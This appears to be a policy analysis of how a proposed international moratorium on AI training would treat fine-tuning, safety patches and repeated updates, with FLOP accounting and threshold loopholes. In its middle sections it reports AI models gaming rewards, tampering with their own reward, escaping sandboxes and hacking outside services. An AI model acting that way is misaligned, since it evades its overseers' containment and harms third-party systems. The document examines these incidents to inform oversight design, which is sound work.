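| Separate sites | Yes, elsewhere | Yes, elsewhere | Yes, elsewhere, with nightly transfers | Yes, elsewhere |

Only the approved list can allow the patch and refuse the coding run. It is also the most laborious of the five to operate.

### A total freeze and the safety patch

A freeze requires the least judgment from an inspector. The authority records a hash of the model's weights, which is a short number calculated from the whole file that changes if any weight does. The inspector later recalculates the hash and compares the two. The inspector doesn't have to read the hospital's notes or predict what a job will teach the model. The check also detects updates of any size, even one that changes only 13 weights.

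The inspector has to know that the chips are running the file with the matching hash. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, discusses a related control, which would let chips run only models on an approved list so that they couldn't run one capable of banned AI research. This is looser than a freeze, because an authority could add new versions to the list. Proprietary chips and software make it hard to prove which model is running, and the closest precedent, copy protection on films and music, has a poor track record. Even a harmless change, such as converting the weights to a lower precision, changes the hash, so the provider would have to register every conversion.

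The freeze would leave customers with special needs with worse performance or higher computing costs. The hospital could put sample notes in its prompts, but if these added 5,000 tokens to each request, then after about 4,000 requests the extra computation would exceed what training the adapter would have taken. The provider could avoid much of this extra computation by storing the model's intermediate results for the repeated text.

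The more serious objection is that a freeze blocks the safety patch as well as the coding run, since both change weights. The provider could still add a warning to the model's instructions or put a filter in front of it. But AI companies' filters are often trained models themselves, so a freeze that covered every AI at the site would stop the provider from retraining them. A drafter should at least limit the freeze to the model that answers users.

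The provider could also go back to an older version of the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking (earning rewards without doing the task properly). Going back only helps if the older version lacks the fault. Anthropic also changed the training tasks and resumed training, which a freeze would forbid.

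Training can make a large difference to safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra, which the company was then preparing for release, refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that try to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques. The results suggest that a provider limited to filters and instructions would lose an important tool, though they come from the company's own tests of two different models and don't measure what a single patch would achieve.

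A total freeze would probably collapse the first time someone found a serious fault in a model. The authority would have to leave the fault in place, switch the model off for everyone, or improvise an exception.

### Approved purposes and methods

The draft agreement addresses the safety objection with exceptions and a list of approved techniques. Article IV lets the CTB authorize "specific carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. An exempted run may exceed the Strict Threshold under CTB oversight, and one between the Monitored and Strict Thresholds may receive a presumption of approval.

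This reply is incomplete because the exception for safety evaluations doesn't clearly cover repairs, which change a model's behavior rather than measure it. The Director-General could add repairs to the exceptions, but the United States and China could each veto the addition. A company with a faulty model might therefore need a rival government's consent to repair it.

The emergency power in Article III doesn't extend to the rules for inference clusters, so it can't give the patch the permission required to run on one. It lets the Director-General change the FLOP thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the patch is already below every threshold. Such a change lasts 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approves it for longer. A drafter who wants to allow safety repairs should name them as an exception, say where providers may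 carry them out, and set a deadline for the authority's decision.

Runs above the Monitored Threshold may use only the training methods on the CTB's AI Technique Whitelist. In an emergency, a provider using a listed method would at least not have to justify the method. But the list can't distinguish the patch from the coding run, because the same reinforcement learning algorithm works for both, as it did when DeepSeek trained R1.

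The list is better suited to detecting banned research. Someone might develop a better algorithm on a few hidden chips and then want to train with it on a large monitored cluster. Scher proposes that inspectors review training code to confirm that every algorithm in it was already known or is irrelevant to frontier AI. A training run on coding tasks would pass this review if it used a known algorithm, however much it improved the model.

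An authority can refuse the coding run only if it also considers the content of the training. In Scher's example for new models, code could make up no more than 5 percent of the training data, and the finished model would have to score below a set limit on tests of AI research. The coding run would clearly break such a rule. A patch that taught the model to refuse to help with cyberattacks might break it too, because many of its examples would contain code.

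Reviewing purposes and content takes a lot of work, because the inspector needs the training code, the data, the reward and some evidence that the operator ran the job it declared. For runs above the Monitored Threshold, Scher and colleagues would give CTB staff supervised access to the data, with a log of each access and protections against copying. If an authority extended this to small jobs, the hospital would have to let international inspectors see patient records to get a summary in the right format. Small customers would suffer most from the delay and paperwork.

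Williams and colleagues suggest that if regulators place duties on downstream developers, they should limit the burden by using criteria to select a subset, ideally those likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level. The potential for harm is greater if the original model is highly capable or its weights are public. Developers in this subset might have to test the modified model for new dangerous capabilities or report incidents it causes. Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance and duties on the original developer, and add direct duties only where downstream developers could still create unacceptable risk.

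By this standard, the hospital's adapter would need little or no review. The standard was not written for cases like the coding run, where the provider is modifying its own model, but it gives a sensible answer there too. The authority would still have to estimate a job's risk before it runs, and those estimates are likely to be wrong fairly often.

Approval can go wrong even when the reviewer has full access, as it did at Anthropic. The company trains its models in reinforcement learning environments, which consist of tasks, tools and a way to score the results. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month, wrote a common specification, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before use. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as broken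 tasks and rewards that a model could get by cheating. Some faulty environments still stayed in use, in some cases because human reviewers dismissed the automated warnings as false alarms.

The company also tested what happens without these checks by deliberately training a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain it, and attack other systems. It would also tamper with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. An authority that approved training tasks by their stated purpose could miss environments like these, because a task with a harmless purpose can still reward cheating.

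A moratorium would make the reviewers' work easier in one respect. Anthropic noted in a later assessment that reducing reward hacking "becomes harder as models advance". If models hardly advanced, the authority could spend years learning how the same few models respond to training.

### Private adapters on a fixed base

Checking who receives an update is simpler than judging its purpose. A private-adapter rule keeps the hospital's service and much of the certainty of a freeze, because the inspector can still compare the base model with a recorded hash. If an adapter turns out to be harmful, it affects only one customer, and the provider can delete it to give that customer the original model back.

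The rule would mainly harm users of the shared model, since it blocks the safety patch. A provider could get around this by attaching the patch to each customer's requests as a "private" adapter, but it could distribute any other improvement in the same way. The rule would also end shared updates like Cursor's.

Besides the hash of the base model, the inspector would need records of which requests used which adapter, for as long as the service ran.

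The rule would most likely fail because a private adapter can be powerful. Given Thinking Machines' results with rank-1 adapters, the coding run would lose little by training only an adapter. If the adapter's one customer were the provider's own research department, few people would receive it, but they would be the people best placed to build more advanced AI with it.

### A compute allowance

Under an allowance, the operator can calculate in advance whether a job is legal. The inspector doesn't need to know what the hospital's notes contain or who will use the result, and the same limit applies to every customer. Article IV of the draft is the published version of this rule and exempts runs below 10^22 FLOP. It would place almost no burden on customers, so its main drawback would be the risk to the public if a small run turned out to be dangerous.

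The inspector has to know what counts as one run and how much training each run involved. On an inference cluster, the inspector has to pick out a small amount of training from a very large amount of serving.

All four requests, including the coding run, would pass under a limit of 10^22 FLOP per run. A lower limit might exclude the coding run, but under the assumptions used here that run is only about three times as large as the safety patch. If the patch needed longer answers, it could easily be the larger of the two. A FLOP limit therefore can't reliably distinguish a repair from an improvement of similar size.

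Scher and colleagues' draft combines the allowance with a ban on research into better training methods, which should slow the rate at which small runs become more powerful. A drafter who copied the allowance without the research ban would get a much weaker rule.

### Separate training sites

Moving fine-tuning elsewhere makes the inference cluster much easier to inspect, because any training there is then a violation. The CTB could slow the connections between chips without making exceptions for legal fine-tuning. It could also concentrate its inspectors at the training sites, since Article VII already allows different verification methods for different clusters.

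*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared computing follows the rules and checking that no undeclared computing is taking place. If training and inference happened at separate sites, inspectors would do most of the detailed checking of declared training at the training site. At the inference cluster, they would need to confirm that the chips did no training and that each new weight file had the same hash as a file approved at a declared training site.

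These sites could be small. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s could train more than 6,000 adapters of the hospital's size in a week, or finish the safety patch in about 11 hours. Nightly adapters for a million users would need about 170 chips running around the clock, less than 2 percent of the 10,000 at the example site. Inspectors would have much more time to notice a violation at a site with 170 chips, because it would take about a week to reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP, compared with 2.8 hours for the whole cluster.

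This would require two changes to the draft. Clusters of 16 H100s or fewer don't need to be in a declared facility, so the rule should require providers to declare a fine-tuning site whatever its size. Article II also treats machines as a single cluster if the bandwidth between them exceeds 25 gigabits per second or if they are networked to work together. A training site and the inference cluster it supplies might therefore count as one cluster unless the rule allowed them to exchange finished files. The bandwidth limit itself would not be a serious obstacle, because a connection at exactly 25 gigabits per second could carry a million adapters with 3 million weights each, or about 6 terabytes, in 32 minutes.

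Providers would pay for the second site and its inspectors, and a small provider might have to rent space from a competitor. The hospital's notes would have to go to another facility, possibly in another country, which health privacy law may not allow.

The rule's main weakness is that it specifies where training happens but not what kind of training is allowed. Sixteen H100s could finish the coding run in under a day and a half. A fine-tuning site would also have the model's weights, fast connections and experienced staff, so it could become a laboratory for improving the model. The site would need its own allowance or approved list.

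A provider can also split a reinforcement learning run between the training site and the inference cluster. The inference cluster could generate the answers and run the frozen reference model while appearing to serve customers. In the recipe that takes 10 FLOP per parameter per token, inspectors who counted only the work at the training site would miss up to two-fifths of the run's compute.

### The company pauses of 2026

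In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training. They were responding to security incidents rather than enforcing a moratorium, but they had to decide in practice which kinds of training to stop and which to continue.

Fortune (2026) reported that in July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, at which its rules require stronger safeguards during development. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks "on our latest models intended for deployment". It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. According to Fortune, smaller training runs, evaluations,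 other research and work on customer products continued.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called the paused work "deployment-focused" training, which describes the purpose of the training, while OpenAI's own wording describes the models. The difference would matter in a legal text, because a company could argue that a ban on "deployment-focused" work doesn't cover reinforcement learning to make Astra safer, since the purpose of that training is safety. OpenAI's wording does cover it, because Astra was a new model intended for deployment.

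OpenAI also treated some kinds of inference differently from others. Immediately after the incident, it paused inference with its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each workload separately before deciding whether it could resume. Many workloads involving Astra couldn't resume until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems, and it moved safety and alignment work first.

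The distinction by size did not last either. In mid-August, small runs continued while the largest one waited. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, after its new security requirements were in place. According to OpenAI, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1.

Anthropic wrote on August 31 that it had "paused higher-risk RL environments on pre-release models for several weeks", while lower-risk environments kept running. During the pause, the company built a classifier to detect models that try to probe or escape their test environment. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time of the post, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review and others were on hold until a better version of the classifier was ready. Anthropic could not have trained that classifier under a freeze that covered every AI at the site.

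Neither post mentions customer fine-tuning, and both concern new or unreleased models, so the hospital's adapter would probably have been unaffected. The safety patch would have been among the first jobs to resume at OpenAI. Both companies would probably have stopped a coding run on a new model if it let the model execute its own code. These outcomes are close to what a moratorium's supporters would want, and both companies reached them by examining individual workloads and environments. But OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used computing power equal to about 20 percent of the inference it monitored.

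But the companies were sorting training jobs by the danger that a model would escape or attack something during training. They could resume a job once they had contained it better. A moratorium authority would be more concerned with what the model could do after training, which containment during the coding run would not change. OpenAI and Anthropic could also inspect all of their own code, data and logs, while an outside inspector would depend on an operator that might have reasons to hide some of them.

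## Setting the size of an allowance

Any rule that permits some training on an inference cluster needs a limit, which drafters could set in FLOP per job, as a share of the cluster's capacity, as a fraction of the compute used to train the base model, or as a number of changed weights. A limit that sounds small in one unit can be very large in another. For instance, one percent of the example site's capacity for a year is about two-fifths of the compute used to train the model the site serves.

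That comparison assumes that the site's model, with 37 billion active parameters, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, as DeepSeek-V3 did. It also assumes that the chips work in 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of their peak speed, which for an H100 is 990 trillion operations per second. The site's 10,000 chips then achieve

10,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second

The notes to the draft agreement assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, which is 2.5 times faster. The calculations in this section use the slower speed unless noted. Apart from the sources' own figures, they do not come from any published proposal.

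### FLOP per job

The draft requires approval above 10^22 FLOP. The customer's full fine-tuning job on 10 million tokens takes about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP, so that threshold equals about 4,500 such jobs, far more than most customers need. A limit of 10^20 FLOP would still allow full fine-tuning on 450 million tokens, but it would block the safety patch, which takes about 6 × 10^20. A limit of 10^21 would allow the patch but block the coding run, which takes 1.9 × 10^21. The engineers could get under that limit by using 270,000 answers instead of 500,000, and the smaller run might improve the model nearly as much.

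FLOP per job is the easiest unit for an operator to apply, because the operator can calculate the total before the job starts. The limit is also the same at every site. It is stricter for larger models because they need more computation per token, and this is probably an advantage for a moratorium. 10^22 FLOP is enough to train the example model on 45 billion tokens, but a model with ten times as many active parameters on only 4.5 billion. The unit's main gap is that it doesn't limit how many jobs an operator runs.

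### A share of the cluster's capacity

A percentage limit would close that gap by covering all training at the site. Suppose the operator may use 1 percent of its capacity for training. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the allowance is

0.01 × (4 × 10^18) × (31.5 × 10^6) ≈ 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP

This yearly allowance is more than twelve times the 10^23 FLOP at which the draft bans post-training, and it would be enough for about 560,000 of the customer's jobs. It equals 876,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek used 147,000 hours on similar chips for all the post-training that produced R1, so the operator could repeat that work almost six times a year. The limit would have to be 0.08 percent to keep the yearly total below 10^23 FLOP.

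An allowance set as a percentage also grows with the site. An operator with 100,000 chips would get ten times the allowance of one with 10,000 for the same model, and any operator could increase its allowance by buying chips. But the danger from a training run depends on the run and the model, not on how many other chips at the site serve customers.

The period over which inspectors measure the percentage also matters. With a yearly limit of 1 percent, the operator could train on every chip for three and a half days, then stop, and still comply. A daily limit of 1 percent would allow 14 minutes at full speed each day, or 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP. The yearly total would be the same, but the operator would have to spread a large run over many days.

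A better version would assign training to particular chips. One server with eight H100s is 0.08 percent of the site and would take a year of continuous work to reach 10^23 FLOP. It could complete about 120 of the customer's jobs a day if they fit in its memory. Full fine-tuning of a large model may well not fit, so several servers with a lower speed limit might be needed in practice. Either way, the authority would limit the speed of training as well as the total amount.

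How often inspectors need to check depends on how quickly a violation could happen. If the operator diverted the whole site to training, it would reach 10^22 FLOP in 42 minutes and 10^23 in about seven hours. With 8-bit arithmetic at the same 40 percent utilization, it would take half as long. A weekly inspection would therefore be almost useless against a violation on the whole site. One check at a random time each day would have a 29 percent chance of falling within a seven-hour run, and nine independent random checks a day would raise the chance to about 95 percent. Even then, a check could come in the seventh hour, too late to prevent the violation. These figures support the requirement for continuous verification in Article VII of the draft.

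They also show how accurate the verification has to be. An inspector who could account for 99 percent of the site's possible computation would still be missing 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP a year. To rule out a hidden run of 10^23 FLOP by accounting alone, the inspector would have to account for 99.92 percent. Percentages are more useful for stating this measurement error than for setting the allowance.

### A fraction of the original training compute

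The European Union already uses a fraction of the base model's training compute as a threshold for modifications, although for a different purpose. Its AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model and recognizes that fine-tuning can turn one model into another, but it doesn't specify when the company doing the fine-tuning becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than one third of the original model's training compute as a sign of such a change.

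One third of the example model's training compute is 10^24 FLOP, ten times the draft's limit on post-training. The draft's limit is about 3 percent of that training compute. The gap would be wider for a larger base model, since one third of 10^26 FLOP is 3.3 × 10^25, or 330 times the limit.

The two numbers have different functions. A company that passes the one-third mark in the Commission's guidelines can continue training, but it takes on duties. It has to document its modification, have a copyright policy for the new training data, and publish a summary of that data. If the Act classes the original model as posing systemic risk, which it presumes above 10^25 FLOP, the company must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that modify a model become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", so that most developers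 can build on existing models without a heavy regulatory burden. A high threshold suits that aim, but it is not evidence that training below it is safe.

The European Commission justifies the fraction in its guidelines by saying it expects this much training to change a model significantly, but it cites no experiment. Its argument for using a fraction instead of a fixed FLOP limit is more detailed. Training on the same data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. The Commission wants to avoid discouraging people from modifying small models. Under a moratorium, using a fraction would be a serious flaw, because the models closest to the frontier would get the largest allowances.

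A drafter who copied the rule would also exempt the company best placed to improve the model. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the one-third test applies only to downstream companies. Any later training by the original provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model. The coding run at the example site would therefore not trigger the rule, whatever its size. The hospital's adapter is less certain. According to a footnote in the guidelines, when a customer fine-tunes through a provider's interface, control over the weights may help to decide who made the modification, and at the example site the provider controls the weights.

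Applying the fraction also requires knowing the original model's training compute, which companies often keep secret. A modifier that doesn't know this figure and can't estimate it instead uses a threshold of one third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. If the example model's training compute were unknown, the threshold would fall from 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A moratorium authority would do better to require the original developer to report the figure.

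The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) appear to be current, since their official page offers the text of July 18, 2025 and no amended version. They are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers on August 2, 2026 and sent model providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

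Two American proposals set different thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed 15 percent, which is 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP for the example model and applies to the sum of several runs as well as to a single one. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used a fixed amount instead of a percentage. It would have treated a fine-tuned model as a new regulated model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. The rule would have applied only to base models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so the limit was at most 30 percent of the original compute. Like the EU's rule, both proposals were meant to decide which models need oversight, not to ban the training.

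### The number of weights changed

An authority could instead limit how many weights a job trains. A rank-16 adapter for an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has 1/256 as many weights as the matrix itself. If the authority allowed the same fraction of the example model's active weights, the limit would be about 145 million weights. The hospital's adapter would comply, but full fine-tuning would exceed the limit even if it used only one example.

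Computation would remain unrestricted, so the operator could spend a full year of the whole site's computation, about 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP, on training the same 145 million weights. Given the results with rank-1 adapters, the coding run could also easily comply.

The weight limit would do more to restrict memorization. If each weight stores roughly 2 bits and each token of text takes roughly 1 bit, 145 million weights could store about 290 million tokens, or 29 times the hospital's notes. An inspector can also count the weights in a finished adapter file without having watched the training. A weight limit could therefore usefully supplement a FLOP limit, but not replace it.

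The next table converts the limits into the same terms. The last column shows how long the whole site would take to use up each allowance.

| Limit | FLOP on the example model | Full fine-tuning jobs of 10 million tokens | Time for the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP per job | 10^22 | 4,500 | 42 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP per job | 10^23 | 45,000 | 7 hours |
| 15% of the base's training compute | 4.5 × 10^23 | 200,000 | 32 hours |
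| One third of the base's training compute | 10^24 | 450,000 | 70 hours |
| 1% of the site's capacity for a year | 1.25 × 10^24 | 560,000 | 88 hours |
| 145 million trained weights | No limit | None, since full fine-tuning trains every weight | No limit |

### What counts toward the total

A FLOP limit also needs accounting rules. The draft defines FLOP by "the number of mathematical operations done" but doesn't list which operations belong to a run, and MIRI acknowledges that FLOP accounting still has technical ambiguities. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines is much more specific. For models with systemic risk, it counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including generating synthetic data (training data written by a model). For other models, it counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights. The example model is below 10^25 FLOP,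 so the narrower definition would normally apply. A provider could then argue that sampling answers during reinforcement learning doesn't count.

The coding run shows how much the choice matters. It trains on 5 billion tokens of the model's own answers, using the recipe that takes 10 FLOP per parameter per token. The last two rows of this table add the assumptions that the engineers generate ten answers for each one they use and that they succeed only on the tenth attempt at the whole run.

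| Work included | FLOP per parameter per token used | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates only | 6 | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| Also the frozen reference model | 8 | 1.5 × 10^21 |
| Also sampling the answers used | 10 | 1.9 × 10^21 |
| Also nine discarded answers for each one used | 28 | 5.2 × 10^21 |
| Also nine failed attempts at the run | 280 | 5.2 × 10^22 |

A declaration could therefore list the same project as 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP, far below the draft's approval threshold, or as 5.2 × 10^22 FLOP, well above it.

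If the operator generates s answers for each one it uses, the run takes 8 + 2s FLOP per parameter per token, where the 2s is sampling. Leaving out sampling reduces the total by a fifth when the run uses every answer, but by 71 percent when it discards nine out of ten. An operator that used one answer in 36 could declare just under 10^22 FLOP while using almost 10^23. Sampling therefore has to count, including the discarded answers. The Commission takes the same position on synthetic data that isn't public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count all 100.

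Developers don't seem to have published measurements of how much of their reinforcement learning compute goes into sampling. Chip time would be a misleading substitute. If generation ran at 10 percent of peak speed and the rest of the run at 40 percent, sampling would take half the chip time in the basic recipe but a fifth of the FLOP. An inspector using chip hours and an operator counting operations could therefore get different shares for sampling from accurate records of the same run.

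The Commission doesn't count the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. Under a moratorium, an operator could easily exploit this exception by generating a billion answers, posting them online and then training on them as public data. The moratorium should count the generation of data for training, even if the operator later publishes the data.

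Answers to real customers need different treatment. The site can perform 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP in a day, so if the count included every answer the operator considered as training data and rejected, seven hours of serving at that speed could put even a tiny job over the post-training limit. It would be more sensible to count answers to customers only if the operator trains on them, and to count every answer generated for training, used or not. If the operator trains on 5 billion tokens of customer answers, generating them adds 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP to the count, a third of what the weight updates take. This rule would give the operator an incentive to disguise its own sampling as customer traffic.

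A provider can also train on answers from a stronger model, which is called distillation. The Commission leaves out the compute that trained the stronger model. Counting it would make almost any use of a frontier model's answers illegal, since that training alone would exceed the limit. But leaving it out understates what the job can achieve. Pistillo and Villalobos cite MiniMA, a model distilled from a version of Llama 2 using 50 times less compute. They recommend that regulators assume a saving of up to tenfold. At the full tenfold, a distillation job of 10^22 FLOP would count as 10^23 under the draft. The factor is crude, though, because a job that teaches a hospital's format should not get the same multiplier as one that copies a frontier model's reasoning.

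A moratorium should also depart from EU practice by counting failed runs. The Commission doesn't count experiments whose results the developer discards, on the reasoning that they improve the model only through what people learn from them. But Scher and colleagues include "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters" in their definition of a training run. (Hyperparameters are settings such as the learning rate, and a search tries many combinations to find the best.) Such a search includes the unsuccessful trials, so their compute presumably counts. A moratorium should count it because an inspector can't know during a run whether the operator will later call it a failure. This would barely affect small customers. If the hospital's adapter took 20 attempts, they would total about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, still less than a three-hundredth of 10^22.

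The table below compares the Commission's treatment of models with systemic risk with rules that would suit a moratorium. The last column is a suggestion and is not taken from the guidelines or the draft.

| Computation | The Commission's count | A rule for a moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers, used or discarded | Counts, unless the data are public | Count |
| Customers' answers later used for training | No specific rule | Count only those used |
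| Failed experiments | Need not count | Count |
| Training a separate reward model | Need not count | Count, since it is also a training run |
| Training the teacher in distillation | Need not count | Leave out, but review the use of stronger teachers |
| Tests that only measure the model | Need not count | Leave out |
| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | Need not count | Count, since it looks like other work on the chip |
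| Low-precision operations | Count the same as any other | Count the same as any other |

A developer short of memory can discard the results of the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass, which raises the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token to as much as 8. At 8 FLOP, the customer's job would take 3 × 10^18 FLOP instead of 2.2 × 10^18.

Low precision matters because a chip can do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time. If the rule converted everything to 16-bit equivalents, an 8-bit operation might count as half, and an operator could do twice as many operations within its allowance. The draft prevents this by taking the higher of the two counts. A 32-bit operation would presumably count as two under the draft, but it counts as one under the Commission's guidelines.

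Compute estimates are never exact, and the Commission accepts one that the provider believes is accurate within 30 percent. With the same tolerance, a run declared at 9.9 × 10^21 FLOP could actually use 1.29 × 10^22. An authority that wanted to be sure a run stayed below 10^22 FLOP would have to refuse declarations above about 7.7 × 10^21.

### Why a fixed limit becomes looser

Even with perfect accounting, the same number of FLOP will produce a better model as training methods and data improve. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold each year, an estimate that Scher and colleagues take from Ho and others, then after t years a run of 10^22 FLOP could do what once took

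10^22 × 3^t FLOP

After about 2.1 years, a training run at a fixed limit could do what took 10^23 FLOP at the start. After 4.2 years, it would match a run of 10^24, the size at which the draft bans all training. A limit set as a fraction of the base model's compute would also loosen, because that compute doesn't change. A limit set as a share of the site's capacity would loosen too, and faster replacement chips would loosen it further. The limit on unmonitored clusters has the same problem, since after two years 16 chips could do the work that 144 did at the start.

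The trend is only a rough guide to fine-tuning, because it comes mainly from pre-training and may not be steady. MIRI believes that recent progress has been much faster than threefold. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, alone reduced the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. An authority that reviewed its limits every two years could miss such a change.

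The draft's research ban is meant to slow this down, but inspectors check for new algorithms only in runs above 10^22 FLOP. Nobody reviews the code for smaller runs, and MIRI admits it is gambling that illicit research won't make 10^22 FLOP enough to create superintelligence. An exemption for small fine-tuning jobs is therefore most exposed to secret improvements below that threshold, where the draft provides the least information about them. Inspecting a random sample of small jobs would help, but would somewhat reduce customers' privacy.

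The EU's experience suggests that officials may be slow to change a number once it is law. In February 2026 the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the AI Act's compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments wanted an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. Developers are spending more compute, and tens of models were about to exceed the EU's threshold, which was chosen in 2023. That brings more companies under regulation than lawmakers expected. An outdated allowance under a moratorium would err in the opposite direction, by permitting more dangerous training.

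Under the draft, either the United States or China can veto a lasting change to the thresholds, so a disagreement leaves the old number in place. A drafter could reverse this default by cutting the allowance to a third of its previous level each year unless both countries vote to keep it. Starting from 10^22 FLOP, the limit would drop below the size of the coding run after about a year and a half and below that of the safety patch after two and a half years. The hospital's adapter would stay within the limit for about eight years. If algorithms improved at the assumed rate, the patch would also need less compute each year and would stay within the limit. If the research ban worked and algorithms did not improve, the shrinking limit would block repairs without making anyone safer, and the two governments would have to agree to stop the reductions.

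## Counting repeated updates

Even an allowance that shrinks every year applies to one training run at a time, and a provider can start another run the next day. Suppose the operator of the example site updates its shared model every night on 1 billion tokens of new text. One update takes

6 × (37 × 10^9) × 10^9 ≈ 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP

Each nightly update uses about 2 percent of the Monitored Threshold, and the whole site could finish it in under a minute. No single update comes near any limit in the draft agreement, but the total passes 10^22 FLOP after about 45 nights and 10^23 FLOP after about 450 nights, or 15 months.

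An operator could run updates much faster. A run just under 10^22 FLOP takes the whole site 42 minutes. After 300 of these runs, in less than nine days, the operator would have used as much compute on updates as the developer used to train the original model, and no single run would have needed approval.

### What the draft agreement counts

Article IV of Scher and colleagues' draft sets its limits for "any training run" and "any post-training run". No clause in Articles II to XV adds successive runs together, and the notes to those articles don't discuss doing so. Read literally, the draft treats each night's update as a separate post-training run that needs no approval, however many came before it.

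A regulator could try to treat the whole series as one run. The draft defines a training run as a "computational process", and its examples include "iterative self-play or curriculum training", both of which proceed in many rounds. This argument is fairly strong if the operator runs the same program on a fixed schedule, but weaker if engineers choose new data each day and decide each time whether to continue. The draft has no test for telling these cases apart, such as a minimum gap between runs.

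Article VIII comes closer to a rule against evasion, because it restricts research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds in Article IV". This might cover someone who studies how best to split up a large run. It would be harder to apply to a provider that updates its model every night because customers want it up to date. The clause concerns research, and the provider's reason for the updates is an ordinary commercial one.

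The rules on hardware are stricter. Under Article V, countries may not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to avoid declaring a cluster. Scher and colleagues anticipated that someone might split up a cluster, but they wrote no equivalent rule for runs. A provider's lawyer could cite the difference as evidence that the draft permits splitting a run.

The CTB could propose a new definition, but the United States or China could veto it. Its emergency power covers the size of the thresholds but apparently not the definition of a run. In an emergency, the Director-General could therefore catch the nightly updates only by lowering the Monitored Threshold below 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP for everyone. The safety patch, at 6 × 10^20 FLOP, would then need approval too.

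The gap also weakens an argument for leaving small clusters uninspected. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, and suggests that others might detect a run of such unprecedented length. But a service that updates its model every night for two years would not look unusual. At the speed the draft assumes, 16 chips could finish each update in about four hours, so the whole series could run outside any declared facility.

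### Fine-tuning as a gap in compute thresholds

Pistillo and Villalobos describe the same problem in laws that use compute to decide which models need oversight. In their example, a developer has a Model A below the legal threshold and wants a more capable one. If it trains a new Model B above the threshold, it takes on legal duties. It could instead fine-tune Model A on general-purpose data, using an amount of compute that is below the threshold by itself but exceeds it when added to the compute used in the original training. The developer may then have a model as capable as Model B without those duties.

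Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations but did not say whether fine-tuning counted. California's vetoed SB 1047 counted fine-tuning only if the base model was already above 10^26 operations, so a developer could have heavily fine-tuned a 10^25-operation model without any of that additional training counting.

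The EU's AI Act does better because it refers to the "cumulative" compute used in training, and one of its recitals includes fine-tuning in that total. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that fine-tuning probably counts, although it is unclear whether very small amounts do. The recital covers work to improve a model "prior to deployment", which does not clearly cover nightly updates to a model already in service. A regulator could reply that each night's version is itself a model, which the provider trains before deploying.

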